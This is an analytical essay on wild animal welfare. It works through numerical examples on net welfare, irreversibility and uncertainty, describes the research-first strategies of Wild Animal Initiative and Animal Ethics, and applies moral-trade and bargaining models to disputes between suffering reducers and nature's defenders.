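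Plant's arithmetic is persuasive for an adult zebra but much less so for a fish that dies on its first day. Plant therefore accuses Tomasik of a bait and switch, because his argument persuades with the example of zebras but relies on the numbers of insects and fish. Plant suggests that animals with few young need more flexible behaviour, and so stronger feelings, than animals with many young, whose survival can depend more on luck. Tomasik agrees with the general trend but thinks small animals still matter more in total because there are so many of them. He also points out that most people consider some animals with many young sentient, such as fish and some small birds and mammals.

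Biologists have often called species with many young and little parental care r-selected, and those with few young and more care K-selected. The r-selected label covers very different lives, so it is a poor guide to welfare. A co-founder of Wild Animal Initiative writes in *Why Research into Wild Animal Suffering Concerns me* that learning about particular animals weakened their belief that r-selected ones mostly have bad lives. They also became less sure how long a short life feels to the animal living it. Another contributor's list of work that challenges the pessimistic view includes two pieces on life history, one of them about plant-eating insects, that Kim Cuddington wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Browning and Veit suspect that many wild animals, if not most, have happy lives, but they accept that the balance may be negative for some species whose young mostly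 die almost immediately.

### A thousand eggs

A simple example shows how much the answer depends on things nobody has measured. Suppose a fish lays 1,000 eggs and two of the young grow up. Let L be the net value of a survivor's whole life, and let d be the badness of a life that ends early, after subtracting anything good in it. Let p be the probability that the young are sentient, meaning that they can feel anything at all. The expected total for the brood is

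2L − 998pd,

which is negative unless L is greater than 499pd. If the young are certainly sentient, each survivor's life must be at least 499 times as good as an early death is bad. If there is only a one per cent chance that they are sentient, L needs to be only about five times d.

This table gives the expected total in units of d for three possible values of a survivor's life:

| Net value of a survivor's life | p = 1 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
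|---|---|---|---|
| 10d | −978 | −80 | +10 |
| 100d | −798 | +100 | +190 |
| 1,000d | +1,002 | +1,900 | +1,990 |

These are averages over two very different possibilities. When a survivor's life is worth 10d and p is 0.01, the true total is +20d if the young can't feel anything and −978d if they can. The average can therefore be slightly positive even when there is a small chance of a very bad outcome.

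L can also be smaller if many of the young die before they can feel. If 900 die as embryos at that stage and the other 98 certainly can feel, L has to be only 49 times d. One Atlantic cod hatchling in a million survives, so L would have to be about a million times d if every hatchling can feel, and about 10,000 times d if there is a one per cent chance that they can.

The most abundant wild animals are fish and invertebrates. *Three preconditions for helping wild animals at scale*, an article on the EA Forum, notes that many people assume these animals aren't sentient, but that recent reviews of the research give many of them a higher probability of sentience than is commonly believed. That would raise p, but it is little evidence about when in development sentience begins. Estimates of d depend on the disputed reasoning about evolution and pain, and those of L depend on trade-offs like the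 one over the zebra.

Plant doubts that anyone could ever settle these disputes. Two people who disagree about which of two containers holds more water can weigh them, but if they disagree about whether a zebra's life is good on balance, they can't find out who is right by measuring anything, even if both know all the biology. Ng was more hopeful. He thought researchers could combine evidence from animals' choices, physiology and behaviour into a good if imperfect assessment, and he pointed out that archaeologists and cosmologists also study things they can't measure precisely.

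### Uncertainty about facts and about values

Some of this uncertainty concerns facts, such as whether newly hatched fish feel pain. The rest concerns values, and more biology won't remove it. In a comment on Freitas-Groff's post, Vinding distinguishes three meanings of the claim that suffering predominates in nature:

- There is a greater quantity of suffering than of happiness.
- The suffering is worse than the happiness is good, even if there is less of it.
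- People have a stronger duty to reduce the suffering than to promote or protect the happiness.

Freitas-Groff replied that his claim was about quantities. In the fish example, someone who counts suffering k times as much as happiness must multiply d by k, so the survivors' lives have to be k times as good to make up for the early deaths. L also falls, because survivors suffer too. On a threshold view, no number of good lives can make up for even one of the young dying in extreme agony.

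Tomasik goes further and denies that there is any fact about whether nature contains more happiness or suffering. He thinks people have to choose how to measure the two, and that the choice is a moral one. If he is right, two people could know everything about a zebra's brain and still disagree about whether its life was worth living. Plant objects that this view undermines Tomasik's original claim, which sounded like a claim about animals. Tomasik has largely conceded the point by explaining that his claim was shorthand for saying that even people who don't give suffering extra weight might find the balance negative once they consider its main sources.

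### Why an irreversible act needs more confidence

Suppose someone could painlessly remove a population of animals, with no other effects. If nobody removes it, the population will last for T years, and research will show after t years whether the animals' lives are good or bad. Each year counts as +1 if their lives are good and −1 if bad, and q is the probability that their lives are bad.

Removing the animals now improves matters by T(2q − 1) on average. Waiting for the research and removing them only if their lives are bad improves matters by (T − t)q. Removing them now is therefore better only if

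q > T / (T + t).

If T is 100 years and t is 20, q must be above 83 per cent. If someone could bring the animals back after 20 years without expense or harm, q would only need to be above 50 per cent, because a mistake would last only 20 years. The 33-point difference comes entirely from the chance to learn more while the choice remains open.

That makes the argument weaker than it first appears, because it works only if we can learn something by waiting. If Plant is right that nobody can ever find out, t equals T and the threshold drops back to 50 per cent. We can't consistently argue both that the question is unanswerable and that we should wait for the answer. There may still be other reasons to wait, such as the chance that people will become wiser about values or find better ways to help.

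The example also assumes that the good and bad possibilities are equally large, and for many species they aren't. In the earlier fish case, suppose a survivor's life is worth 10d and research will show within 20 years whether the young are sentient. Removal now is then better than waiting if the probability of sentience is above about 9 per cent. If there were no prospect of learning more, the threshold would be about 2 per cent. Irreversibility therefore raises the threshold more than fourfold, but it is still low. A strict negative utilitarian has even less reason to wait, because on that view nothing good can be lost.

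So the case for restraint can't rest on irreversibility alone. It also has to include what the example leaves out, which is that nobody knows how to remove wild animals on a large scale without pain, and nobody can remove one species without affecting others or the people who depend on the same ecosystem. Plant points out that removing lions to spare zebras would let the zebra population grow, with unclear effects on every other animal. Ng favoured "extreme caution" before disturbing the biosphere. He agreed that ecosystems were too dangerous to tamper with given the science of his time, and he did not recommend large interventions in the near future.

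There is a modest reason to expect disturbance to do harm on average, though some unknown side effects would be good. Gloor takes it from Michael St Jules, who argues that animals have adapted to particular temperatures, diseases and levels of competition, so random changes are more likely to harm them than help them. Large interventions would also harm people in fairly predictable ways. Gloor thinks that even someone convinced that suffering predominates in nature has strong reasons not to campaign to destroy the rainforest. He cites irreversibility, knock-on effects, and norms against fanaticism and against acting alone on a contested view.

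### Improving lives and removing them

The co-founder of Wild Animal Initiative says their moral views changed as they reflected on their life, which gave them reason to be less confident in their present views. They prefer reversible actions that look good on many moral theories, and think improving animals' welfare is one, even for a negative utilitarian.

Classical utilitarians, suffering-focused people and believers in animal rights all have a reason to support treating a painful disease in animals that will go on living. Conservationists rarely have a reason to object unless the treatment harms the ecosystem. Removing the animals appeals only to people who think the animals' lives are bad on balance or who give no weight to happiness. It also conflicts with any view on which killing is wrong in itself. Perhaps an animal facing nothing but misery has no interest in living on, and so no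 right that killing it would violate, but someone who destroys a habitat can't select only the miserable animals.

Plant concludes that the balance of happiness and suffering matters mainly to people who want to destroy habitats. Almost every moral view gives us a reason to relieve suffering when that is easy, whether the animal's life is good or bad on the whole, as long as relief doesn't change how many animals there are. But curing a disease may let more animals survive and breed, and if the additional lives are bad, the cure may do harm. Wild Animal Initiative notes that many efforts to help animals aim to increase their numbers, which would be harmful if the animals' lives were, on average, bad on the whole.

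Ng suggests that lower birth rates could raise the total welfare of wild animals, because fewer young would die early. Suppose each adult has ten young, of which three survive, and that a survivor's life is worth 2 and an early death −1. The total is 3 × 2 − 7 = −1. If each adult had only five young and two survived, the total would be 2 × 2 − 3 = +1, even though each survivor's life and each early death would be worth the same as before. The numbers are invented, but in the standard model of competing species that Ng used, lower birth rates don't reduce the eventual size of the population. Real ecosystems may not follow the model, and the example doesn't show which measures wildlife managers can already use. It does show why someone who believes that most wild lives are bad need not want the animals gone.

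Choosing actions that many moral views accept also has a drawback, because those actions may do less good by any one view's standard. People who are certain of their own theory have no reason to accept this drawback except to cooperate with others, but for people who are uncertain, choosing such actions is a sensible way to avoid a disastrous mistake.

### Leaving nature alone is also a choice

Appeals to uncertainty usually favour the status quo, and there is a serious objection to this. If most wild animals' lives are bad, every year of delay adds an enormous amount of suffering, which is as irreversible as death. The formula above includes this suffering, so waiting can be the wrong choice under it.

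Tomasik makes a similar point against people who want to preserve habitats. If it is too hard to know whether an ecosystem contains more happiness than suffering, preserving it may be as misguided as destroying it, even by the preservers' own standards. He thinks Plant's uncertainty supports more research rather than an assumption that nature is best left alone. People already interfere with nature when they build cities, roads and mines, spray insecticides and warm the climate, mostly without asking how this affects individual animals. Tomasik therefore thinks the question is often how to intervene in nature rather than whether to.

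In *Why Research into Wild Animal Suffering Concerns me*, one contributor complains that people who otherwise see little moral difference between causing and allowing harm talk as if it were worse to wrongly judge animals' lives bad than to wrongly judge them good. For a consequentialist, the complaint is fair. The two mistakes are equally bad if they lead to the same loss of welfare, and one may feel worse than the other because of the omission bias that Ajantaival describes. People who believe in a duty not to kill do have a reason to treat the mistakes differently, but that duty is not evidence that wild lives are good.

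Another contributor answers that it is harder to bring a species back than to eliminate it. This is true, and it justifies asking for more evidence before eliminating one, but not putting off every kind of help, which is what Ng feared. He asked whether people who could one day greatly reduce animals' suffering, at small cost and very small risk to themselves, should cautiously help or "postpone indefinitely". He compared this with rich countries deciding whether to help poor ones, and asked his readers to imagine belonging to one of the suffering species.

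Many decisions about wild animals are small and easy to reverse, so uncertainty about their lives is little reason to leave things as they are. Gloor's examples include replacing a lawn with gravel, which people already do for reasons unrelated to animals. Someone making that choice can reasonably consider whether they think most insects' lives are good or bad. The argument from irreversibility applies to adding animals as well as removing them. If a future civilisation spread wildlife to other planets, this might be as hard to reverse as an extinction, and the civilisation would be doing it without knowing whether the animals' lives were worth living.

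## Why do wild animal welfare organisations put research before large interventions?

Wild animal welfare organisations think nobody yet knows how to improve wild animals' lives on a large scale without a serious risk of making them worse. They therefore put much of their effort into research and into persuading scientists to do more of it. In *A landscape analysis of wild animal welfare*, Rethink Priorities compared five organisations and found that their main tactic was outreach to academics. The organisations were also cautious about controversial ways of reducing harms that humans don't cause.

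Critics suspect that this research will lead to a recommendation to eliminate wild animals. Whether they are right depends on what the organisations want to find out and what they would do with the findings.

### How Wild Animal Initiative expects research to help

Wild Animal Initiative describes its strategy as a chain of four steps:

1. It conducts research, makes grants and offers services to scientists.
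2. These activities build a scientific field devoted to wild animal welfare.
3. Advocates and policymakers use what the field discovers.
4. Wild animals' lives improve on a large scale.

Wild Animal Initiative could have hired its own scientists and skipped the second step. In *WAI is starting phase 3 of field building* (2026), Luke, who has worked there since it began, explains that universities already have laboratories, field sites and a culture of peer review. Officials are also more likely to trust an established academic field, and such a field might eventually attract public money, though Luke says it still depends almost entirely on the organisation for funding.

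Wild animal welfare organisations put building the field ahead of helping animals soon. Wild Animal Initiative (2020) told a charity evaluator that direct impact on animals was "rarely a primary consideration" when it chose its own research projects.

Wild Animal Initiative favours research on natural threats such as starvation and disease. It also looks for research that could benefit very large numbers of animals and that nobody else is likely to fund. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, insects are a high priority for both reasons. Endangered species rarely qualify because they have few members, but the organisation might still fund a study of one if the study tested a method that would also work on common species.

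In *13 new research grants awarded* (2026), Wild Animal Initiative announced $727,658 for 13 projects, chosen from 400 expressions of interest. The largest grant, $180,000, pays for a study of whether the calls of frogs in Panama reveal infection and stress. Other teams will study rats in cities, fear in hermit crabs and how snails respond to rewards and punishments. Five projects concern invertebrates and receive about 29 per cent of the money. Most of the projects develop or test ways of measuring welfare. Only one, a $10,000 study of a gentler way to move ant colonies off building land, will test a welfare intervention.

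In its 2025 review *Wild Animal Initiative*, Animal Charity Evaluators counted $4.7 million in grants to 72 projects since 2023. Wild Animal Initiative set a target budget of $4.1 million for 2026 and wanted another $3.1 million for more ambitious work, such as speeding up the development of rodent contraceptives and setting up university research centres.

Luke divides the organisation's history into three phases. Until about 2023, it tried to make the subject respectable and encouraged ecologists and animal welfare scientists to try it. It then began to favour more numerous animals and more important causes of suffering. The third phase is just starting. The organisation now wants projects to build on each other, which few have done so far. A researcher will be able to start with a small grant to study a poorly understood species, then apply for grants to test measures of its welfare and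 to study what affects it. Intervention Grants come last, and Luke expects most research programmes to need several projects before they reach that stage.

### Why large interventions need so much knowledge

Some researchers say that helping wild animals at scale first requires valid measurement, technical ability and stakeholder buy-in. Suppose someone wants to vaccinate foxes against a painful disease. Valid measurement means being able to tell whether the foxes are better off and what happens to their prey if more foxes survive. Technical ability means having a vaccine that works in bait, is cheap to spread over large areas, affects only foxes, and has effects that can be reversed if something goes wrong. Stakeholder buy-in means that scientists, funders and governments are willing to help, and that nobody with the power to stop the project does so.

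An intervention that fails any of these three conditions will probably not help animals at scale. Meeting all three may not be enough, since there could be other conditions nobody has thought of.

Scientists are still far from being able to measure wild animal welfare well. A co-founder of Wild Animal Initiative, who no longer works there but whose spouse does, explains why in an essay for Good Structures. Nobody can observe an animal's feelings directly, so scientists infer them from signs such as hormones, injuries and behaviour. In one test, they see whether an animal treats an ambiguous signal as probably good or probably bad, because an animal in a worse state may expect bad outcomes. Scientists have checked many of these signs in only a few species, if at all. Even in farmed animals, different signs don't always lead to the same conclusion.

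Predicting side effects is even harder. A community of 500 species has about 250,000 pairings in which one species might affect another. The most comprehensive database of such interactions contains about 120,000 for the whole world, and often doesn't record how strong they are. One of the most ambitious ecosystem models sorts all organisms into nine types and treats areas of about 100 square kilometres as single units. It can't predict what would happen if one farm stopped using pesticides.

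The co-founder concludes that people can currently trust only small interventions that leave the rest of the ecosystem alone. This is a good argument against large interventions now, but a weaker one for spending money on field-building, because the research might take too long or never produce anything useful. The co-founder estimates that good ecological models could take 30 to 120 years to develop, and admits that this forecast isn't sophisticated.

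The co-founder built a simple model to show that the research is still worth funding. It assumes that about $240 million of research would have a 1-in-200 chance of leading to one successful intervention, which would improve the lives of animals on 1.9 million acres by 1 per cent for up to five years. On these assumptions, the research is an estimated ten times as cost-effective as campaigns to free hens from cages. The estimate ranges from 0.2 to 40 times, with about a 27 per cent chance that the research would be less cost-effective than the campaigns. The co-founder calls some of the assumptions very pessimistic, but nobody has measured any of them.

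Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that each $1 million Wild Animal Initiative spends produces, among other things, five completed projects by grant recipients, four peer-reviewed papers by those recipients and one newly tested measure of welfare. It declined to estimate how many animals the charity helps per dollar. It recommends the charity because it finds the strategy convincing, but warns that the results depend on policymakers and advocates whom the charity doesn't control.

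### How Animal Ethics differs

Animal Ethics also supports research on how to help wild animals, but it gives more attention to changing how people think about animals. An Animal Ethics article on strategy discusses both. The organisation recommends working on high-priority questions now and leaving foundational ones for later. Wild Animal Initiative is more inclined to start with foundational questions, such as how to compare welfare across very different species, though the two organisations may define "foundational" differently.

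*Conversation with Leah McKelvie and Oscar Horta, Animal Ethics*, an older interview by Animal Charity Evaluators, reports that Animal Ethics planned to combine research programmes with outreach against speciesism, which means giving animals less consideration because of their species. Animal Ethics also relied on volunteers in many countries and translated its material into several languages. *Animal Ethics*, an earlier review by Animal Charity Evaluators, described the organisation's goals as long-term and its impact as difficult to measure. Wild Animal Initiative also has long-term goals and an impact that is difficult to measure.

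Wild Animal Initiative and Animal Ethics work closely together. In 2020, Wild Animal Initiative was holding monthly calls with the leaders of Animal Ethics and Rethink Priorities to share plans and discuss messaging. When Animal Ethics had a grant for a project that Wild Animal Initiative's staff were better placed to finish, it passed the remaining money to them.

### From removing predators to studying welfare

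Early writing on the subject was often much more radical. In Reducing Suffering's *Efforts to help wild animals should be effective, not idealistic*, Tomasik generally favours changing how people use land and reducing primary productivity, the amount of plant growth available for animals to eat. Less food means fewer animals, and he finds this effect easier to predict than the effects of changes higher up the food chain. He also thinks eliminating the predators of large herbivores would probably be good, because more large herbivores would leave less food for huge numbers of small animals. Others proposed genetically altering predators to eat plants.

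By 2018, people working in the field were moving away from proposals to eliminate animals. Abraham Rowe helped organise the first wild animal welfare summit that year and co-founded Wild Animal Initiative the following year. In *Why Research into Wild Animal Suffering Concerns me*, he recalls that the summit's participants unanimously judged the case for eliminating animals to be unproductive. This is one organiser's recollection, and he doesn't say who attended or how they reached agreement. "Unproductive" could mean either that the view was wrong or that discussing it did the field no good.

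Rowe's own views changed for more than tactical reasons. When he began writing about the subject around 2014, he was much more sympathetic to the radical position. He found it overwhelming to learn how many animals die young, and he thinks this makes people want an intervention with conclusive results. Later research persuaded him that people have more promising ways to help, and that many animals, though he says "definitely not most", live better lives than he had thought.

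He also came to doubt his intuition that a life with 30 good years and 10 years of suffering is better than one with three good minutes and one minute of suffering, even though the proportions are the same. He adds that almost nobody in the field had a background in biology or ecology when he started. Many people now do, and he thinks they would rightly regard much of the early writing as oversimplified.

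Some of the change was in wording, however. On a public panel in 2018, Rowe described an experiment that Utility Farm, his earlier organisation, had run twice. Participants read versions of a paragraph about helping wild animals that differed only in their verbs, and they were much more receptive to "stewarding" nature than to "intervening" in it. Rowe also said that paving over a wood and promoting veganism help animals in the same way, although people react to them very differently. Another panellist still expected the eventual goal to be dramatic changes to ecosystems, decades or perhaps nearly a century away, after much more research and public discussion.

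The panel also discussed how the old framing put off academics. Rowe knew of several who had been enthusiastic until they looked into the movement's history and became wary of being associated with it. This is a serious obstacle for an organisation whose strategy depends on recruiting scientists.

A Wild Animal Initiative staff member has since described a change in how the idea is presented. Effective altruists, the staff member says, often begin by explaining that nature is brutal and that we should destroy habitats or eliminate predators. The staff prefer to say that people know a lot about how humans harm animals but very little about natural harms. The staff add that they would like to protect animals from disease and starvation, but are doing research first because ecosystems are complicated. Most people, including scientists, respond well to this. The main difficulty is that listeners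 tend to confuse the idea with protecting endangered species.

These are the impressions of someone whose job includes making the subject appealing, so they are weak evidence of how the public would react to a proposal to reduce a wild population. A more appealing introduction is also misleading if it hides what an organisation intends to do. Wild Animal Initiative doesn't seem to be hiding plans to remove predators or destroy habitats, since none of the 13 projects it chose to fund in 2026 studies how to do either.

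### Will the research conclude that animals would be better off dead?

The opening post of *Why Research into Wild Animal Suffering Concerns me* argues that suffering is fairly easy to measure, but that it is probably impossible to determine what makes an animal's life worth living. It predicts that researchers will therefore count only the suffering and conclude, after a few decades, that most animals would be better off dead. The writer would object to purging the world of animals "regardless of how convincing the research is".

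Most people who oppose factory farming think it would be better if its victims had never existed, and many wild animals may live lives at least as bad. A former worker in the field asked what should happen if the same conclusion were true of those wild animals. The writer conceded that opposing research because one might dislike its results is a denial of science, but still worried that the research might convince people with different ethics and leave the writer unable to answer them.

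This version of the worry is more reasonable. The former worker answered that people love nature and depend on it, so persuading the public to destroy it would take an extraordinarily convincing argument. That is probably true, but it offers less protection against someone who doesn't need the public's permission. Another contributor, who doubts that good lives can make up for bad ones, thought that advocating elimination would be counterproductive even if negative utilitarians ran all the organisations, and that trying to do it secretly would be very risky.

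By the end, the replies had addressed most of the writer's concerns. They said they could accept gradually replacing the world with something better, but not destroying it to prevent suffering.

The writer's prediction about measurement was partly wrong, because scientists in this field look for signs of good experiences as well as bad ones. But it was also partly right, because most of the signs they study can show that one animal is better off than another, or that an animal is better off than it was last month, but not where the neutral point lies, below which a life contains more bad than good.

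That limitation matters for some decisions but not for others. If a farmer replaces a slow poison with one that kills the same number of rats painlessly, the rats are better off wherever the neutral point is. But suppose that a government must choose between a forest with 1,000 animals whose welfare scores 6 on average and a grassland with 200 animals whose welfare scores 4. If we assume that the scale works equally well for all these animals, the totals depend on which score counts as neutral:

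| Neutral score | Total for the forest | Total for the grassland |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6,000 | +800 |
| 5 | +1,000 | −200 |
| 7 | −1,000 | −600 |

The forest is better if the neutral score is below 6.5, and the grassland is better if it is above. The animals in the forest are better off in either case, so more precise scores for each animal wouldn't determine which habitat is better. Current research is therefore unlikely to prove whether most animals would be better off dead.

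### What the organisations have put in writing

In *Ensuring positive outcomes when managing wildlife for welfare* (2026), Wild Animal Initiative recommends starting small, choosing interventions that should have little effect on other species, and monitoring the results. It accepts that some early interventions may do more harm than good, but calls these "safe mistakes" if they are easy to reverse and closely monitored. In 2020, it also said that it wanted to avoid unilateral actions with major preventable consequences for the rest of the movement.

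These commitments about method rule out a sudden attempt to eliminate wild animals, but neither Wild Animal Initiative's mission statement nor its *Frequently Asked Questions* contains a promise never to recommend eliminating a population. The organisation explicitly asks whether people should reduce populations whose members inevitably have net-negative lives. It also promotes Luke Hecht's research on population density, which it summarises as showing that relatively small reductions might sometimes greatly improve animals' welfare. Both the question and the research imply that people may choose how many animals there are.

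If people stop farming animals, they will use enormous areas of pasture and cropland for something else. Wild Animal Initiative warned in 2020 that this land could then contain more suffering than factory farming does now. If a government immediately turned abandoned pasture into a national park, it might lose the chance to create a new kind of ecosystem that was better for the animals. In 2026, the organisation still hoped that people would someday choose between habitats by comparing the total welfare of the animals in them, but it said that nobody knows enough to do this yet.

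This resembles Tomasik's interest in land use, and the best habitat by this standard might have very few animals. But Tomasik starts from the belief that fewer animals would generally be better, whereas Wild Animal Initiative wants to find out which habitats are good for the animals in them. It is also thinking of land that people will change anyway.

A scientific organisation can't promise what its research will show, but it could promise not to support certain actions whatever the findings, as a hospital might promise not to kill patients however poor their prospects. This would reassure critics, but the promise would have to rest on a moral view that not all the organisation's supporters share, and it might prevent the organisation from helping animals whose lives are terrible.

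Organisations that put research first avoid the hard question when their interventions leave the number of animals roughly unchanged. When a choice would change how many animals live, or which kinds, they are postponing the question, and research alone can't settle it because the answer depends partly on values.

Putting research first delays direct help for animals. In the comments on Luke's article, one reader complains that after seven years and many millions of dollars, Wild Animal Initiative can't point to a single animal whose life it has improved. A former staff member replies that nobody knows whether other ways of helping animals do more good than harm until someone studies their effects on wild animals, so research is worth more than it seems. They estimate that it will take three to five years to find out whether preventing birds from hitting windows is good overall, and five to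 eight to develop rodent contraception that works on a large scale. Neither project would eliminate a species, but both could change how many animals are alive, so anyone deciding whether to recommend them will need at least a rough view of whether those animals' lives are good.

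## What do people who want less suffering gain by compromising with others?

When people who want less suffering disagree with people who want to protect wild nature, each side can try to win outright, or they can look for an arrangement both prefer to a long struggle. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) calls any exchange that is possible because the parties have different moral views a moral trade.

In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants fewer farm animals to suffer. Her friend Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty, and in return Paul stops eating meat. She used to give only about $100 a year, so Paul thinks the extra money is well worth the inconvenience. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Both think the deal makes the world better, even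 though neither has changed the other's mind.

Suffering-focused people have more reason than most to seek compromises with others, because few people share their priorities and almost everyone would resist a strategy that aimed at extinction.

### Bargaining in proportion to power

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik works out what each side should accept by asking how well it would do if it kept fighting. Suppose two groups disagree about the future of a landscape. The suffering reducers think the animals there live such bad lives that removing them all would be best, which is a stronger view than most suffering-focused people hold. Nature's defenders want the landscape left alone. If they fight, the winner decides everything, and the suffering reducers have a 10% chance of winning. Instead, the groups could agree to keep the ecosystem intact and improve the animals' welfare,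 for instance by treating painful diseases.

| Outcome | Value to the suffering reducers | Value to nature's defenders |
|---|---|---|
| All the animals removed | 100 | 0 |
| Untouched nature | 0 | 100 |
| Conflict, on average | 10 | 90 |
| Intact ecosystem with better welfare | 60 | 95 |

Each group scores the outcomes by its own standard, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. The two scales have no common unit, so adding scores across groups makes no sense, but each group can compare the scores in its own column. Conflict gives the suffering reducers an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and nature's defenders an average of 0.9 × 100 = 90. Compared with conflict, the suffering reducers gain 50 points from the compromise, and the defenders gain 5 because they no longer run a 10 per cent risk of losing everything.

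More generally, if the suffering reducers win with probability p, and a deal is worth a to them and b to the defenders, neither side does worse by accepting it as long as

a ≥ 100p and b ≥ 100(1 − p).

The terms of a deal therefore depend on power. Tomasik admits that "might makes right" conflicts with most people's sense of fairness, but he sees no way to avoid it.

People who want less suffering can gain from compromise because they and other groups care about different things. Defenders of nature, for example, may care a great deal about species and predators but much less about whether a particular fox has a painful disease. If every gain for one group were an equal loss for the other, no deal would be better for both than fighting.

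In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want much less suffering in the wild, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of controlling the future. They agree on a deal worth 60 to each, under which the animal welfarists remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as many insects, but leave some of every kind. A compromise can therefore include removing enormous numbers of animals, but not all of them, because the other side values wildlife and has the power to defend it.

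The compromise over the landscape is also unusually generous to the animal welfarists. To illustrate how one side's gain might reduce the other's, Tomasik uses the curve D = 100 − A²/100, where A is the value to the welfarists and D the value to the deep ecologists. He picks a point on it with a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains compared with fighting. When the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, they get about 88 and the welfarists about 34. With the 90 per cent chance in the landscape example, the ecologists get about 95 and the welfarists only about 22. Whether suffering reducers can get 60 depends on how much they can improve animals' lives without damaging what others value.

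### Why some bargains fail

Now suppose the welfare measures would change the landscape more, so that the same compromise is worth only 80 points to nature's defenders. They expect 90 if they fight, so they refuse, even though the suffering reducers would still gain 50 from the compromise.

With the original scores, both sides do at least as well by accepting the compromise if the suffering reducers' chance of winning is between 5 and 60 per cent. With the lower score, the range is 20 to 60 per cent. Even at 80, the compromise would again be better for the defenders if campaigning and lawsuits took more than 10 points from their expected score.

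Ord describes two ways to rescue a deal like this. One is a lottery, such as a 40 per cent chance of the welfare measures and a 60 per cent chance of untouched nature. On average, the suffering reducers then get 0.4 × 60 = 24 and the defenders get 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 100 = 92, so both do better than by fighting. If the scores scale with area, the groups could instead apply the measures to 40 per cent of the landscape. The other way is a side payment. For example, the suffering reducers could fund something else that the defenders value at more than 10 points.

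Side payments have already changed how people use land. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025, an early draft) describes a 1987 deal in which the environmental organisation Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia created protected areas in the Amazon in return. Governments and organisations have made more than 140 similar deals since.

People don't always settle even when a good deal exists. Tomasik suggests that each side may be overconfident. If nature's defenders believe they have a 97 per cent chance of winning, they will turn down a compromise worth 95 per cent of a full victory. Each side may also have a reason to exaggerate its strength.

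Another obstacle is that people treat some values as sacred. According to Tomasik, offering people money to give up a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise, but they are more open to trading it for another sacred value. Someone who would be insulted by an offer of cash for a forest might accept the protection of a different forest in exchange.

Finally, some people value only complete victory. Tomasik gives the example of an agent who thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size, and who would therefore prefer a 50 per cent chance of all the universe's matter to a guaranteed half. He thinks such agents are rare. Someone who thought that reducing suffering was pointless unless all sentient life ended would be in a similar position. A strict negative utilitarian would not, because if total suffering is all that matters, halving it is half as good as ending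 it.

### Trust and the baseline

In Ord's account, each party compares a deal with the default, which is what would happen without the deal. In the landscape example, the default is conflict, worth 10 and 90 points to the two sides. If the suffering reducers never intended to fight, the default would be untouched nature, and the defenders would lose 5 points by accepting the compromise.

The suffering reducers therefore have a reason to seem more dangerous than they are. Ord notices a related problem. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat, hoping that others will pay him to stop. Ord replies that people would stop offering such deals if they came to believe the offers did more harm than good. That works when people can withdraw an offer, but a group that faces a credible threat to its landscape can't remove the threat by refusing to negotiate. A suffering reducer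 who plans to remove animals only in order to get paid for not doing so is practising extortion, and the power-weighted model doesn't distinguish this from sincere disagreement.

The default also determines how much the suffering reducers gain. Suppose nature's defenders would treat some diseases anyway, for reasons of their own, so that their victory would be worth 40 to the suffering reducers instead of 0. Conflict would then be worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 to the suffering reducers, and they would gain 14 points from the compromise instead of 50. Ord uses the term "counterfactual trust" for confidence that the other side wouldn't have acted anyway. He thinks it is harder to establish than "factual trust", which is confidence that the other side is doing what it promised. Paul, for example, may not know himself whether he would have become a vegetarian next year anyway.

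The groups can build factual trust by letting each other inspect the landscape, or by putting money into an account that either would forfeit by breaking the agreement. These measures don't show what would have happened without a deal. Ord recommends short agreements between people who know each other's character, because it is easier to predict what someone would otherwise do this year than over the next decade. Short agreements are a poor fit for helping wild animals, whose welfare may depend on decades of management.

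Trust is a particular problem for strict negative utilitarians. Ord points out that under most forms of consequentialism, it is wrong to keep one's side of a deal when breaking it would do more good, nobody can enforce it, and breaking it won't damage anyone's reputation. The defenders might therefore ask why a group that wants every animal gone would honour an agreement once it had what it wanted. Someone who thinks it is wrong to break promises is easier to trust, and so may be offered better deals.

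Pelc's surveys suggest that ordinary people are open to moral trade but worry whether the other side will keep its word. In the first survey, he asked 2,244 Americans to imagine that they and a stranger were about to give $100 each to opposing political causes, but could agree to give the money to a charity such as a children's hospital instead. Of those asked about a swap between Democrats and Republicans, 86.2 per cent would agree, compared with 73 per cent of those asked about one between supporters and opponents of abortion rights. People with stronger views were less willing. These donations were imaginary, and people who fight over landscapes probably have stronger views than most, so real agreements may be much harder to reach.

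### Repeated dealings, norms and doubt

Tomasik argues for a general habit of cooperation in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014). He recommends helping people with other values, even if you don't care about those values, when this requires little sacrifice and they haven't proved uncooperative.

The essay illustrates this with two clubs that promote rival text editors at a university fair. An hour spent organising the fair brings 10 new members to each club, while an hour on a club's own booth brings 15 to that club alone. Each club counts one point for every member it gains and, because it thinks the other does harm, subtracts half a point for every member the other gains. If both organise, each gains 20 members and scores 20 − 10 = 10. If both work on their booths, each gains 15 members and scores 15 − 7.5 = 7.5. If one works on its booth while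 the other organises, the first scores 20 and the other −2.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Two groups can therefore benefit from helping each other even if each believes the other's work is harmful.

The dilemma is easier to escape when the groups will meet again. Suppose the two sides decide each year how to manage the landscape, and the scores in the table apply to one year at a time. If nature's defenders secretly stop treating the animals, they get 100 that year instead of 95. The suffering reducers then find out and go back to fighting, so the defenders get 90 in an average year from then on. If d is the chance each year that the two sides will still be dealing with each other the next year, cheating pays only if

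100 + 90d/(1 − d) > 95/(1 − d),

which means that d is less than one half. The defenders should keep the agreement if they expect the relationship to last.

The suffering reducers may not have the same incentive, however. If they could remove every animal in one year, they would get 100 every year afterwards, and the defenders couldn't undo it. Repeated dealings discourage cheating only if there is something left to bargain over, so they offer little protection against an irreversible act by a group that could suddenly act alone.

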